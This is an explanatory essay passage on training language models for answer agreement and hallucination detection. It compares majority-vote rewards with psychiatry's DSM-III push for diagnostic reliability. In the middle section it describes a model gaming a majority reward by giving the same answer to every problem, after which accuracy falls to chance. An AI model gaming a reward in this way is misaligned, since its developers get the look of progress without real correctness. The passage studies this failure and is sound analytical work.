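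Developers can also train models to vary their answers. *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* did this, which made repeated hallucinations rarer and semantic entropy better at finding errors. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) used an answer key to make correct answers cluster and keep incorrect ones scattered. Agreement then remains a useful sign of correctness, because the key determined which answers would agree.

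### How close the parallel with psychiatry is

DSM-III and these methods both improved something measurable in place of something that could not be measured. DSM-III improved kappa, and these methods improve the share of matching answers.

Unlike the majority reward, psychiatry's measure, kappa, corrects for chance agreement. If two clinicians gave every patient the same diagnosis, their raw agreement would be 100 percent, but so would their chance agreement, and they would get no credit. A model that answers 1 to every problem gets the full majority reward. Peize Ding tested a comparable correction, a bonus for varying the answers across problems. It stopped the small network from giving the same answer every time, but accuracy still fell to chance.

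Psychiatrists also wrote their criteria down, so Hyman could object to the manual's six-month rule for schizophrenia. Training can raise a model's agreement without anyone stating a rule. The change is spread across millions or billions of weights, so developers usually have to test the model to find out what changed.

But those tests are often much easier to run than psychiatry's. A developer working on maths can check a few hundred answers against a key in minutes, while a follow-up study of patients takes years. The parallel with psychiatry is closest for tasks without an answer key, such as interpreting a historical source. A developer who trains for agreement on such a task would see the reward keep rising and have no measure of accuracy for deciding when to stop.
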